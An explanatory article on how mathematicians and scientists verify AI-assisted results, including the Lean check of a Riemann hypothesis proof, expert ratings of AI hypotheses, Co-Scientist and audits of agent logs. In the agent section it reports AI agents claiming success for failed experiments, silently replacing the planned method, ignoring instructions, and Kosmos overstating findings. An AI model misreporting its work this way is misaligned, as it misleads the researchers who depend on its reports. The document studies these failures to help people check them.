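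Alpöge had steered the research towards a promising approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, an advanced part of number theory. He credits Claude with specific ideas, including how long to make a chain of "theta lifts", which map one kind of mathematical object to another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

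A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is endorsed by the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, and by the Mathlib Initiative. It goes through four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out on his blog on 12 November, before anyone outside knew of the proof.

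Buzzard's first criterion is that the statement is correct. The checkers were fortunate here because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 16 months earlier, so Alpöge could not have shaped it to suit his proof. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding 1 deals with the same difficulty as 1/0. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires a value there, so Mathlib assigns one that has no meaning in the original problem.

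The code also had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. The most detailed public record is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026). He found no errors in any of the 175,187 files and no axioms beyond the standard three. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files on his machine were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out an altered definition hidden in the library.

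The third criterion is that the code proves that statement, not a similar one. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields a different statement that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a sensible precaution, since a subtle mistake in the formal statement might well show up in this test.

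Finally, the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several independent checkers. One of these, nanoda, took about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers ran these checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, in case the original files included malicious code.

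Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, made his own check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the proof checker nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the main results depend and found no errors. He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers, Rubinstein published his scripts, and dozens of other people obtained the same exported file. These facts reduce the concern that the company's AI was checking its own work.

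Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs have unnoticed bugs at once. This overlooks the possibility that Mathlib's formal statement is flawed, though specialists had examined it long before so much depended on it. Sutherland put the probability that anything was wrong at "approximately zero", according to Xataka, and it is hard to justify a much higher figure.

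Volunteers certified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean in about a day, without needing to understand automorphic forms. They needed to know Lean, have computing power, and be able to rely on the number theorists who had vetted one short definition. By contrast, specialists have to read the rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance. Understanding AI reported after the joint statement that mathematicians were still working through it.

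It still takes a specialist to say how far the result extends. News reports often stated that Alpöge had also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the verified theorems cover the family of Dirichlet L-functions, while some versions of the conjecture cover much wider families. The result doesn't apply to those wider families.

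The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. This does not mean that the institute doubts the proof, because its rules set three conditions and compiling Lean code meets none of them. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept it.

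### Shortening and explaining the proof

Volunteers began trying to shorten the proof almost immediately. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument is only 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest builds the tools it needs, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean. Because the argument depends on those tools, only about 8% of the total could be deleted as unused, and the trimmed version never compiled.

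On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released two rewritten versions. One has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for human readers. The other has about 76,000 lines and is meant only to be short. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, whereas an ordinary 12-core computer can build the short version in one to two hours. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Rubinstein had finished checking the short version by the next day and found no errors, and that Sutherland's checks were also favourable. Referees would have to start again on a conventional proof rewritten this heavily, but this repeat check took about a day.

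The widely quoted figure of more than 250,000 pages for the proof's length is wrong. Alpöge had written that his work with the AI came to that length, but said on 23 November that he had been joking. Jay used the figure to estimate that the compact version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, so that estimate has no sound basis either.

Mathematicians want an argument they can follow, not just a shorter program. Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft explanation on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the writing, and by the end of November no one had completed an independent human review of either account.

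These explanations are also AI-suggested results, and Lean does not check them. An explanation may misdescribe a step that is valid in the code. A mathematician who wants to reuse an idea from the proof should trace it back to the formal version or prove it again. There is a separate dispute over whether anyone should build on the theorem before a good explanation exists.

An earlier result of Alpöge's followed a more traditional path. Under his direction, an internal version of Claude produced a 108-page manuscript on complex geometric spaces with the shape of a six-dimensional sphere. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the mathematician Engel then wrote a self-contained exposition, and B. Alexeev formalized the proof in Lean, which checked it by machine.

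An extension of the Riemann proof by another group shows why the list of axioms matters. On 29 November, an organisation called Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of functions, the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and that it relies on three axioms beyond Lean's own, each supposed to represent a theorem from the published literature. Root.cz notes that someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems exactly, which requires a number theorist to read three statements and the papers behind them. Until then, the check shows only that the new result follows if the three axioms are true.

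### Claims at other stages of checking

OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had a formal proof from the start but posed a different difficulty. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. The *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describe a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines that a large group of AI agents produced. An ordinary paper accompanied it.

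A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but a mathematician who spent September studying the paper was studying an argument that the Lean code did not verify. When a claim comes with both a paper and a formal proof, the checker needs to find out whether they contain the same argument.

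On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, a breakdown with no outside force. They supplied a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but according to the November *Notes*, nobody had independently checked it, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the numerical part of the proof. The Riemann proof had passed its check by the end of that month, but anyone who trusted the Navier–Stokes result for that reason would be relying on the reputation of Alpöge, who worked on both.

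The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October (Understanding AI counts 706 results) have to be judged individually. For those with Lean versions, a checker can follow the steps above. A specialist needs to read the others line by line, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Anyone citing a manuscript should look up its current version and find out whether its proof has passed checking.

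On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, "exists", meaning that it has a sound mathematical foundation. The company released the AI's output for two other results it announced that day, but withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. That is a reasonable precaution, but other mathematicians cannot check the proof until it is public.

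### Whether the result is new

A proof assistant can't check whether someone has already solved a problem. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers.

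The proofs were sound, and finding them was useful because old solutions can appear in obscure journals under unfamiliar terminology. The mistake was to treat a website's label as evidence that nobody had solved the problem. Formal verification would not have caught this mistake, since a proof from an old paper compiles just as well as a new one. Bloom could correct it quickly because he knew how he had compiled the list. Before announcing that an AI system has solved an open problem, a company or researcher should ask someone who works on that problem whether it is still open, and search for earlier solutions under other names.

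## Judging a machine-generated hypothesis before it is tested

The person who receives a hypothesis from an AI system has to decide whether it is worth testing, because nobody can verify a hypothesis by reading it. If most of the hypotheses are false, as in the example of 50 true ones among 1,000, this mainly means rejecting false ones. An expert considers the hypothesis's novelty, plausibility and feasibility, and whether a test could refute it. Software can help with part of each of these judgments.

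Suppose an AI system reads the hospital's report and proposes that the drug prevents heart attacks because it lowers C-reactive protein. A language model can search for earlier work on the drug, related drugs and the protein faster than any person. But a cardiologist may know of a trial that a company stopped early and never published, which no search of the literature would find.

The cardiologist would then ask whether the hypothesis fits known biology. C-reactive protein may be only a sign of the disease. If people who inherit unusually high levels of it have no more heart attacks than others, lowering it probably won't help. Software can list the known mechanisms and the evidence for each, but deciding which matter here takes knowledge of the field.

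Whether a trial is feasible depends partly on arithmetic. If 2% of a hospital's patients have a heart attack each year, a one-year trial of a preventive drug in 200 patients would record about four heart attacks, far too few to show whether the drug works. A program can do that calculation, but it may not have the information that the hospital's patients rarely come back for follow-up visits.

The expert also needs to know what result would count against the idea. "The drug may benefit the hearts of some patients" is compatible with almost any outcome. A trial could contradict a more specific claim, such as "Over three years, patients on the drug will have at least 20% fewer heart attacks than similar patients on a placebo." A language model can make a vague claim this specific, but a specialist still has to consider rival explanations. If the drug also lowers blood pressure, fewer heart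 attacks would not show that the protein was involved. If the AI system found the pattern in the hospital's own records, the hypothesis has to be tested on new patients.

### Old ideas in new words

Unfamiliar terminology can hide earlier hypotheses as well as earlier proofs. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 researchers who study language software to assume that each of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers had copied something, and to look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals that were generated with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics the researchers knew well. The other 14 were examples that two other teams had published to demonstrate their systems.

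In 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the researchers found heavy borrowing without credit, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed it. Seven of these documents matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and five combined large parts of two or three. The researchers reported another six cases, but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the earlier papers' authors for confirmation.

One proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty followed a 2023 paper throughout but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had missed the overlap, probably because they were scoring novelty and feasibility and had no reason to suspect copying. A laboratory head can therefore check whether an idea is new more reliably by asking a colleague to find where it came from than by asking how new it seems.

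Software did poorly at the same task. Gupta and Pruthi had a model paraphrase 480 papers to disguise them. Two language models recognised about 89% of the matches when shown a disguised version next to its source. Finding the source was the difficult part, and when the models had to do so through an academic search engine, the figure fell to 51% for one and 69% for the other. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 examples it was given.

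These figures need some caution. The researchers expected to find copying, and in four cases the supposed source's authors lowered the similarity score by at least two points out of five. Nobody examined human proposals with the same suspicion, so the study cannot show that AI systems borrow more than people do. The models are also old. GPT-5 found published solutions to Erdős problems, which suggests that newer models search much better. But Kong and colleagues, whose survey runs to June 2026, still conclude that leading models fail to judge novelty reliably. It probably helps to describe the method in ordinary terms, without the proposal's invented vocabulary, and have a model search for that description. A specialist can then read the closest matches.

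### What scientists thought of AI ideas about their own research

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how experts rate AI hypotheses. Scientists rated hypotheses about problems they had just worked on. The team collected 121,640 preprints from after 2023 in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An AI model extracted each preprint's research question and background, and the team removed passages that revealed the preprint's own hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from that material alone.

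Each author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible. They rated how novel and feasible each one was, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. After excluding careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, or only about one participant for every 18 papers. Participants resembled those who did not reply in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

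On average, the AI ideas scored near the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that language models do worse in fields with competing interpretations and no consensus to imitate.

The models rarely proposed null hypotheses, meaning claims that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Scientists didn't propose them often either, but every model did so even less often, including two systems built for long research tasks. In the hospital example, a null hypothesis would be that lowering C-reactive protein has no effect on heart attacks, which would be well worth testing if many cardiologists believed the opposite. Bao and colleagues think the models propose so few because scientists often leave negative results unpublished, so few appear in the models' training data.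 A reviewer who only chooses among an AI system's suggestions may never consider that the expected effect doesn't exist, so it makes sense to write down the null version of each promising idea and ask whether it is at least as plausible.

Bao and colleagues also looked at about 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rise fits their concern, but the timing alone cannot show that AI caused it.

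Models that answer directly tended to produce similar hypotheses, while "reasoning" models, which work through a problem first, covered a wider range. Agreement among several chatbots on a hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that it is right. Agreement between models from different companies may not be much stronger evidence, because models from the same company were no more alike than models from different ones.

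### What the ratings can and cannot support

Authors know their research question better than almost anyone, but Bao and colleagues found that they preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means essentially the same meaning, authors rated an idea that was 0.1 closer to their own about 0.34 points higher for probability on a nine-point scale, and about 0.3 points lower for novelty. They were also slightly more willing to adopt it (by 0.13 points), even after the analysis accounted for their ratings of its quality.

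Some of this preference may be sound judgment. The authors had usually studied their own hypotheses, and if the evidence supported them, a similar idea was more likely to be true. But the same preference would make an author a poor judge of an idea that contradicts their work, so a second opinion from someone with no stake in that work would be useful.

Probability had the most effect on the scientists' willingness to adopt an idea. An extra point for probability raised it by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing than others to adopt AI ideas, although they did not rate the ideas' quality lower. The difference in willingness between the most and least cited averaged only 0.16 points, but it was about half a point in social science. A senior scientist may therefore be reluctant without having found a fault, so it is worth asking her whether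 she has found one.

The study has two larger limits. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer ones may propose better ideas. The tested models still proposed too few null hypotheses when given internet access and step-by-step reasoning, but current models may differ. More importantly, nobody ran experiments to see which of the rated hypotheses were true, so the ones experts liked may be wrong.

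### When researchers carried the ideas out

One experiment did compare ratings with results, though only for research on language models. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that expert reviewers had already scored as written proposals. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher chose some topics and was randomly assigned an idea from them, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the idea, and could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know the source either, scored the code and a short paper on the results.

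| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

On paper, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Their scores then fell significantly more, and they ended up lower on every measure. The evidence that they were worse by the end is weaker. The final difference is statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but each project received four or five reviews. If each project counts once, the difference could be due to chance. The experiment supports the claim that reviewers overrated the AI ideas on paper, but it does not establish that human ideas are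 better.

The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. When reviewers had only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative. They also noticed faults that were already in the plan, such as weak comparisons, unusual measures of success and heavy computing requirements. A reviewer could look for these before anyone puts 100 hours into the work, by asking what the new method will be compared with and how much computing it will need.

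Some of the AI plans were also too ambitious. Six called for people to evaluate the outputs, sometimes a large panel of native speakers or cultural experts, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In at least one case, the planned human evaluation had been a major reason for the idea's high score. But when Si and colleagues left out all six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

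For most measures, an idea's score on paper was only weakly related to its score after researchers carried it out. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting on paper tended to be less exciting afterwards. These results give little reason to expect experts who read only a proposal to match the reviewer in the earlier calculation. But the evidence is narrow. All the ideas concerned ways to prompt language models, the AI system was from 2024, and 23 of the 66 researchers who started did not finish, though only one left because of the idea itself. A biologist who knows a mechanism well may predict results better than these reviewers did.

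It helps to gather a little evidence early. A two-day trial of the method on a small dataset may reveal more than a third expert's opinion, and if the method fails, the laboratory has lost only about two days of work.

### AI models as judges of ideas

If experts are slow and often unsure, a laboratory may want another AI model to sort the hypotheses instead. Bao and colleagues tested this by giving three models the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' was never above 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, so the AI ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the human ones. The models gave almost every hypothesis a score somewhat above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference.

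The models did somewhat better when Bao and colleagues asked them to pick the better of two ideas. The strongest of the three models agreed with the scientist's preference 59% to 61% of the time, depending on the quality being judged, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could change their answer when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning. The team also trained a model on the scientists' own ratings, and in biology it correctly predicted preferences for 62% to 69% of pairs.

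For comparison, they calculated from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences that human reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61% of the time. The AI judges scored almost as high, but this doesn't establish whether they match human experts at judging hypotheses. The conference reviewers scored finished papers by other people, while the scientists in the survey compared short hypotheses about their own research. The 61% figure does show that a single reviewer's preference deserves little weight when two submissions are close. Noisy human ratings also limit how closely any AI judge can agree with them, so a correlation of 0.35 may understate how good the models are.

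AI-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do, according to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026). An AI review with no objections is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new.

Statistical surprise is another signal that software can compute, and it has a similar weakness. The non-profit institute Ai2 worked with cancer researchers in Seattle on AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for unexpected hypotheses. According to Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without an expert's knowledge of the context. As a hypothetical example, patients who have a certain scan might live longer than expected, but an oncologist would know that doctors don't order the scan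 for people who are already very ill. Ai2 reports that the system became much more useful once the researchers contributed what they knew, but it gives no figures and was describing its own product.

An AI model is more useful when it raises a specific objection that someone can check than when it gives a score such as 7 out of 9, which leaves a specialist with nothing to look up. Ai2 recounts that a researcher used an AI system to test algorithms from his own published papers. The system reported an error in one of them, and he confirmed it and asked the journal to retract the paper. A model can likewise object to a hypothesis by naming the paper that already tested it or a fact that contradicts it. A specialist can look up either in a few minutes.

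### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist has produced some of the best-known AI hypotheses to pass a laboratory test, and specialists were involved throughout. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents built on Google's Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise or revise them. A tournament then ranks the hypotheses with Elo ratings, the method used to rank chess players.

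The ratings rose as the system spent longer on each of 203 research goals. But an AI model also decided the matches behind those ratings, so the rise is mainly evidence that the system rated its own later ideas more highly. In a small test, human experts ranked four AI systems' answers to 11 biomedical problems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give every system an average of about 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions would need larger studies.

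The laboratory work is stronger evidence. In one project, Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist to search 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat any of 34 types of cancer. They showed oncologists the 30 highest-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The oncologists favoured drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse and resistance to treatment, and for which earlier laboratory research suggested a mechanism. The first selection contained five drugs, including binimetinib and pacritinib. The team ran its tests on four leukaemia cell lines and one non-leukaemia cell line.

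Several of the system's proposals, both single drugs and combinations, selectively killed leukaemia cells in a dish at doses relevant to patients. Gottweis and colleagues call the experiments a viability check, and the journal's press release, published by Nature Asia, says the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. The result also reflects both the system's judgment and the oncologists'. To find out how much the oncologists added, a laboratory would also have to test a random sample of the candidates they rejected.

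In a second project, researchers asked Co-Scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types of drug that Co-Scientist recommended had a significant effect against fibrosis. Two out of three is impressive, but the sample is very small. The researchers had also narrowed the search considerably. Gary Peltz, the Stanford professor who worked on the project, told PsyPost that his team had prepared the prompt carefully. It specified the research area (chemical changes that affect how genes work in liver fibrosis) and the experimental method (using small liver tissues grown in the laboratory).

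The third project concerned pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can contribute to antibiotic resistance. The researchers had found in experiments how one family of these pieces came to exist in several bacterial species, but had not published the answer. Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation, that these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses to reach more kinds of bacteria. Since the experiments were complete, nobody had to decide whether the hypothesis deserved a test. But this was a single question, and the researchers who chose it knew it had a good answer.

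In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it would make Co-Scientist available to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. Many of these researchers will not have a panel of oncologists to narrow 30 candidates to five.

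## Checking an AI-run analysis or a claimed discovery

A result that comes with data gives a checker more to work with than an untested hypothesis, because she can open the data and repeat the analysis. There is also far more to check. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that reads about 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code in an average session, then condenses its findings into three or four reports. Nobody will read all that code to check a few pages, so it makes sense to start with quick checks that can expose a bad result early and save the more demanding ones for results that pass.

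| Step | What a non-specialist can do | What takes a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the raw data and logs before the summary | Count the records, look for blanks and impossible values, and compare the plan with what the program ran | Judging whether these data can answer the question at all |
| 2. Run the code on a small case with a known answer | Invent a few records and work out the result by hand | Choosing cases that resemble the awkward parts of the real data |
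| 3. Look for a rival explanation | Replace the key inputs with random ones and see whether the result is still as strong | Thinking of the rivals that people in the field would suspect |
| 4. Search for an earlier discovery | Search papers and databases, using ordinary terms for the finding | Recognising an old finding in a different form, and knowing about unpublished work |
| 5. Replicate | Rerun everything from the raw data, then try a second public dataset | Designing and making new measurements |

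### What the AI system actually did

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, running code and using other tools. It usually keeps a log of these steps. The log is worth reading before the agent's summary because the summary may not match the work recorded in the log.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports four attempts to have AI agents take a machine-learning idea all the way to a finished paper, three of which failed. In one of the failures, the agent was supposed to combine two published methods so that a program could plan ahead in a simulated world. Training was slow, and the agent reached the limits of its computing service when training was 1% complete. It then rewrote the program around a simpler, well-known method, so any paper from that run would not have tested the original idea.

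Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. A person who knows no machine learning could find it by comparing the plan with the log, since the agent announced the change. Only someone who knows both methods could say whether the change ruined the experiment.

Their agents also reverted to outdated software despite instructions, lost track of earlier settings, and reported success when an experiment had obviously failed. The fourth attempt did produce a paper. People toned down the draft's claims before it was submitted to an experimental conference for AI-written research, which accepted it and 47 of the other 253 submissions.

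Those agents used models from 2025. Agents using newer models are much better at engineering, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that they still had poor research judgment. The team gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

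The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, all without human help on the engineering. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent with the lower score had to design a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. It tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

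Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent hid or misrepresented experiments to make its paper look better. Both agents had dropped attractive claims that their tests did not support, but the evidence for dropping them was thin and often came from small or hand-picked datasets. A checker who looks only for inflated claims would miss this problem. When an agent reports a negative result, it helps to ask how hard it tried and whether a competent person would have tried something else. Anyone can estimate the agent's effort from the log, but only a specialist can answer the second question.

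Other AI systems had reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the authors later raised. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that nothing would work. But the reviews listed such objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The authors knew which objections were fatal because they had spent months on the same questions.

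The evidence is limited to two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approaches. The paper discloses that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although that agent found a better dataset. The test did not include Anthropic's strongest model.

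In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample, running three models more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas, such as simulating molecules and identifying dissolved chemicals. In 68% of the logs, the agent obtained a piece of evidence but did not use it. In 71%, it never revised any of its claims, and in only 7% did it use several independent tests to check one hypothesis.

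These agents often reached the right answer anyway, especially on routine tasks, so a test that scores only final answers would not reveal the problem. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, and an AI model did the labelling, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the findings suggest a useful check, which is to look through the log for results that count against the conclusion and see whether the report mentions them.

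### Testing the code on a known answer

Code can run without an error message and still give the wrong answer. In the hospital example, a checker might test the code on ten invented patients. The five on the drug each have a C-reactive protein level of 3, and the other five each have a level of 5, so the difference between the group averages is 2. She then deletes one reading from the second group. The difference should still be 2, but a program that treats a blank as a zero will report 1. This test takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of statistics.

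Few researchers seem to do this. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey. Researchers, nearly all in the United States, described one occasion when they had used AI to help with code and were asked how they had decided whether the output was acceptable.

| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
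| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

Respondents may have done more checking than they wrote down, and many reported two or more checks. A light check is also reasonable for some tasks. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a graph can check the result by looking at it. But several respondents treated a chart as proof that the analysis behind it was correct, and a chart can look tidy even when its numbers are wrong.

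O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between how confident researchers were in their evaluation of the code and which checks they reported, or how many. Researchers who were more confident in their evaluation also tended to be more confident in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task alone. More experienced programmers did not report noticeably different checks either. A colleague's confidence that the code is right is therefore a poor guide to how well she checked it, and it is more useful to ask what data she ran it on.

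Some respondents had good methods. One made two small data files whose answers were easy to work out, and another used a small dataset with a known regression result. A specialist improves on this by choosing harder cases. In the hospital example, the laboratory technician would know to include patients from before and after the blood test changed.

### Where interpretation goes wrong

Code can be correct and still not support the conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues, who develop Kosmos, asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports without seeing the code or papers it cited.

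| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |

Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. A Kosmos report's account of one discovery typically contains about 25 claims, so at that rate around five would be wrong. The figure for interpretation is the least certain, because it is based on only 19 statements, 11 of them accurate, and the developers chose the three reports. Still, the developers' explanation that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones is plausible, and outside evaluators found that Kosmos overstated its claims.

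People act on the interpretation of the numbers, which is harder to verify than the calculations. A reviewer who has time to check only a few statements in such a report should probably still start with the interpretations.

In one of the paper's examples, Kosmos analysed the chemistry of mouse brains that had been cooled. Nine of its top 15 molecules were also in the human scientists' top 15, and its estimates of how much they had changed were almost identical. Kosmos concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and it went further than the scientists by ruling out that the brains were making new ones. But the data recorded only how much of each molecule was present at one moment, and telling recycling from new production requires following the molecules over time. Rerunning the code could not expose this mistake, but a biochemist could see it from a description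 of the experiment.

Other rival explanations are easier to test. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation by asking whether randomly chosen genes would do as well as the ones Kosmos picked. Anyone who can program could run this kind of check.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond differently to radiation. Kosmos proposed a score that combined five such genes. Among 10,000 random sets of five genes, 76% were related to the response at least as strongly as this score. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the hypothesis as false, though "unsupported" might be fairer because the data covered only four types of cell, too few to provide much evidence for or against it.

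The second was a set of 12 genes meant to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a result this strong would be rare if the set's score were unrelated to the cancer's return. Most reviewers would find that convincing, but 37% of random 12-gene sets had an effect at least as large. One likely reason is that many genes reflect how fast a tumour's cells are dividing, so even a random handful may be somewhat predictive. However, the Kosmos set ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of the random sets did, and Nusrat and Nusrat called the result uncertain.

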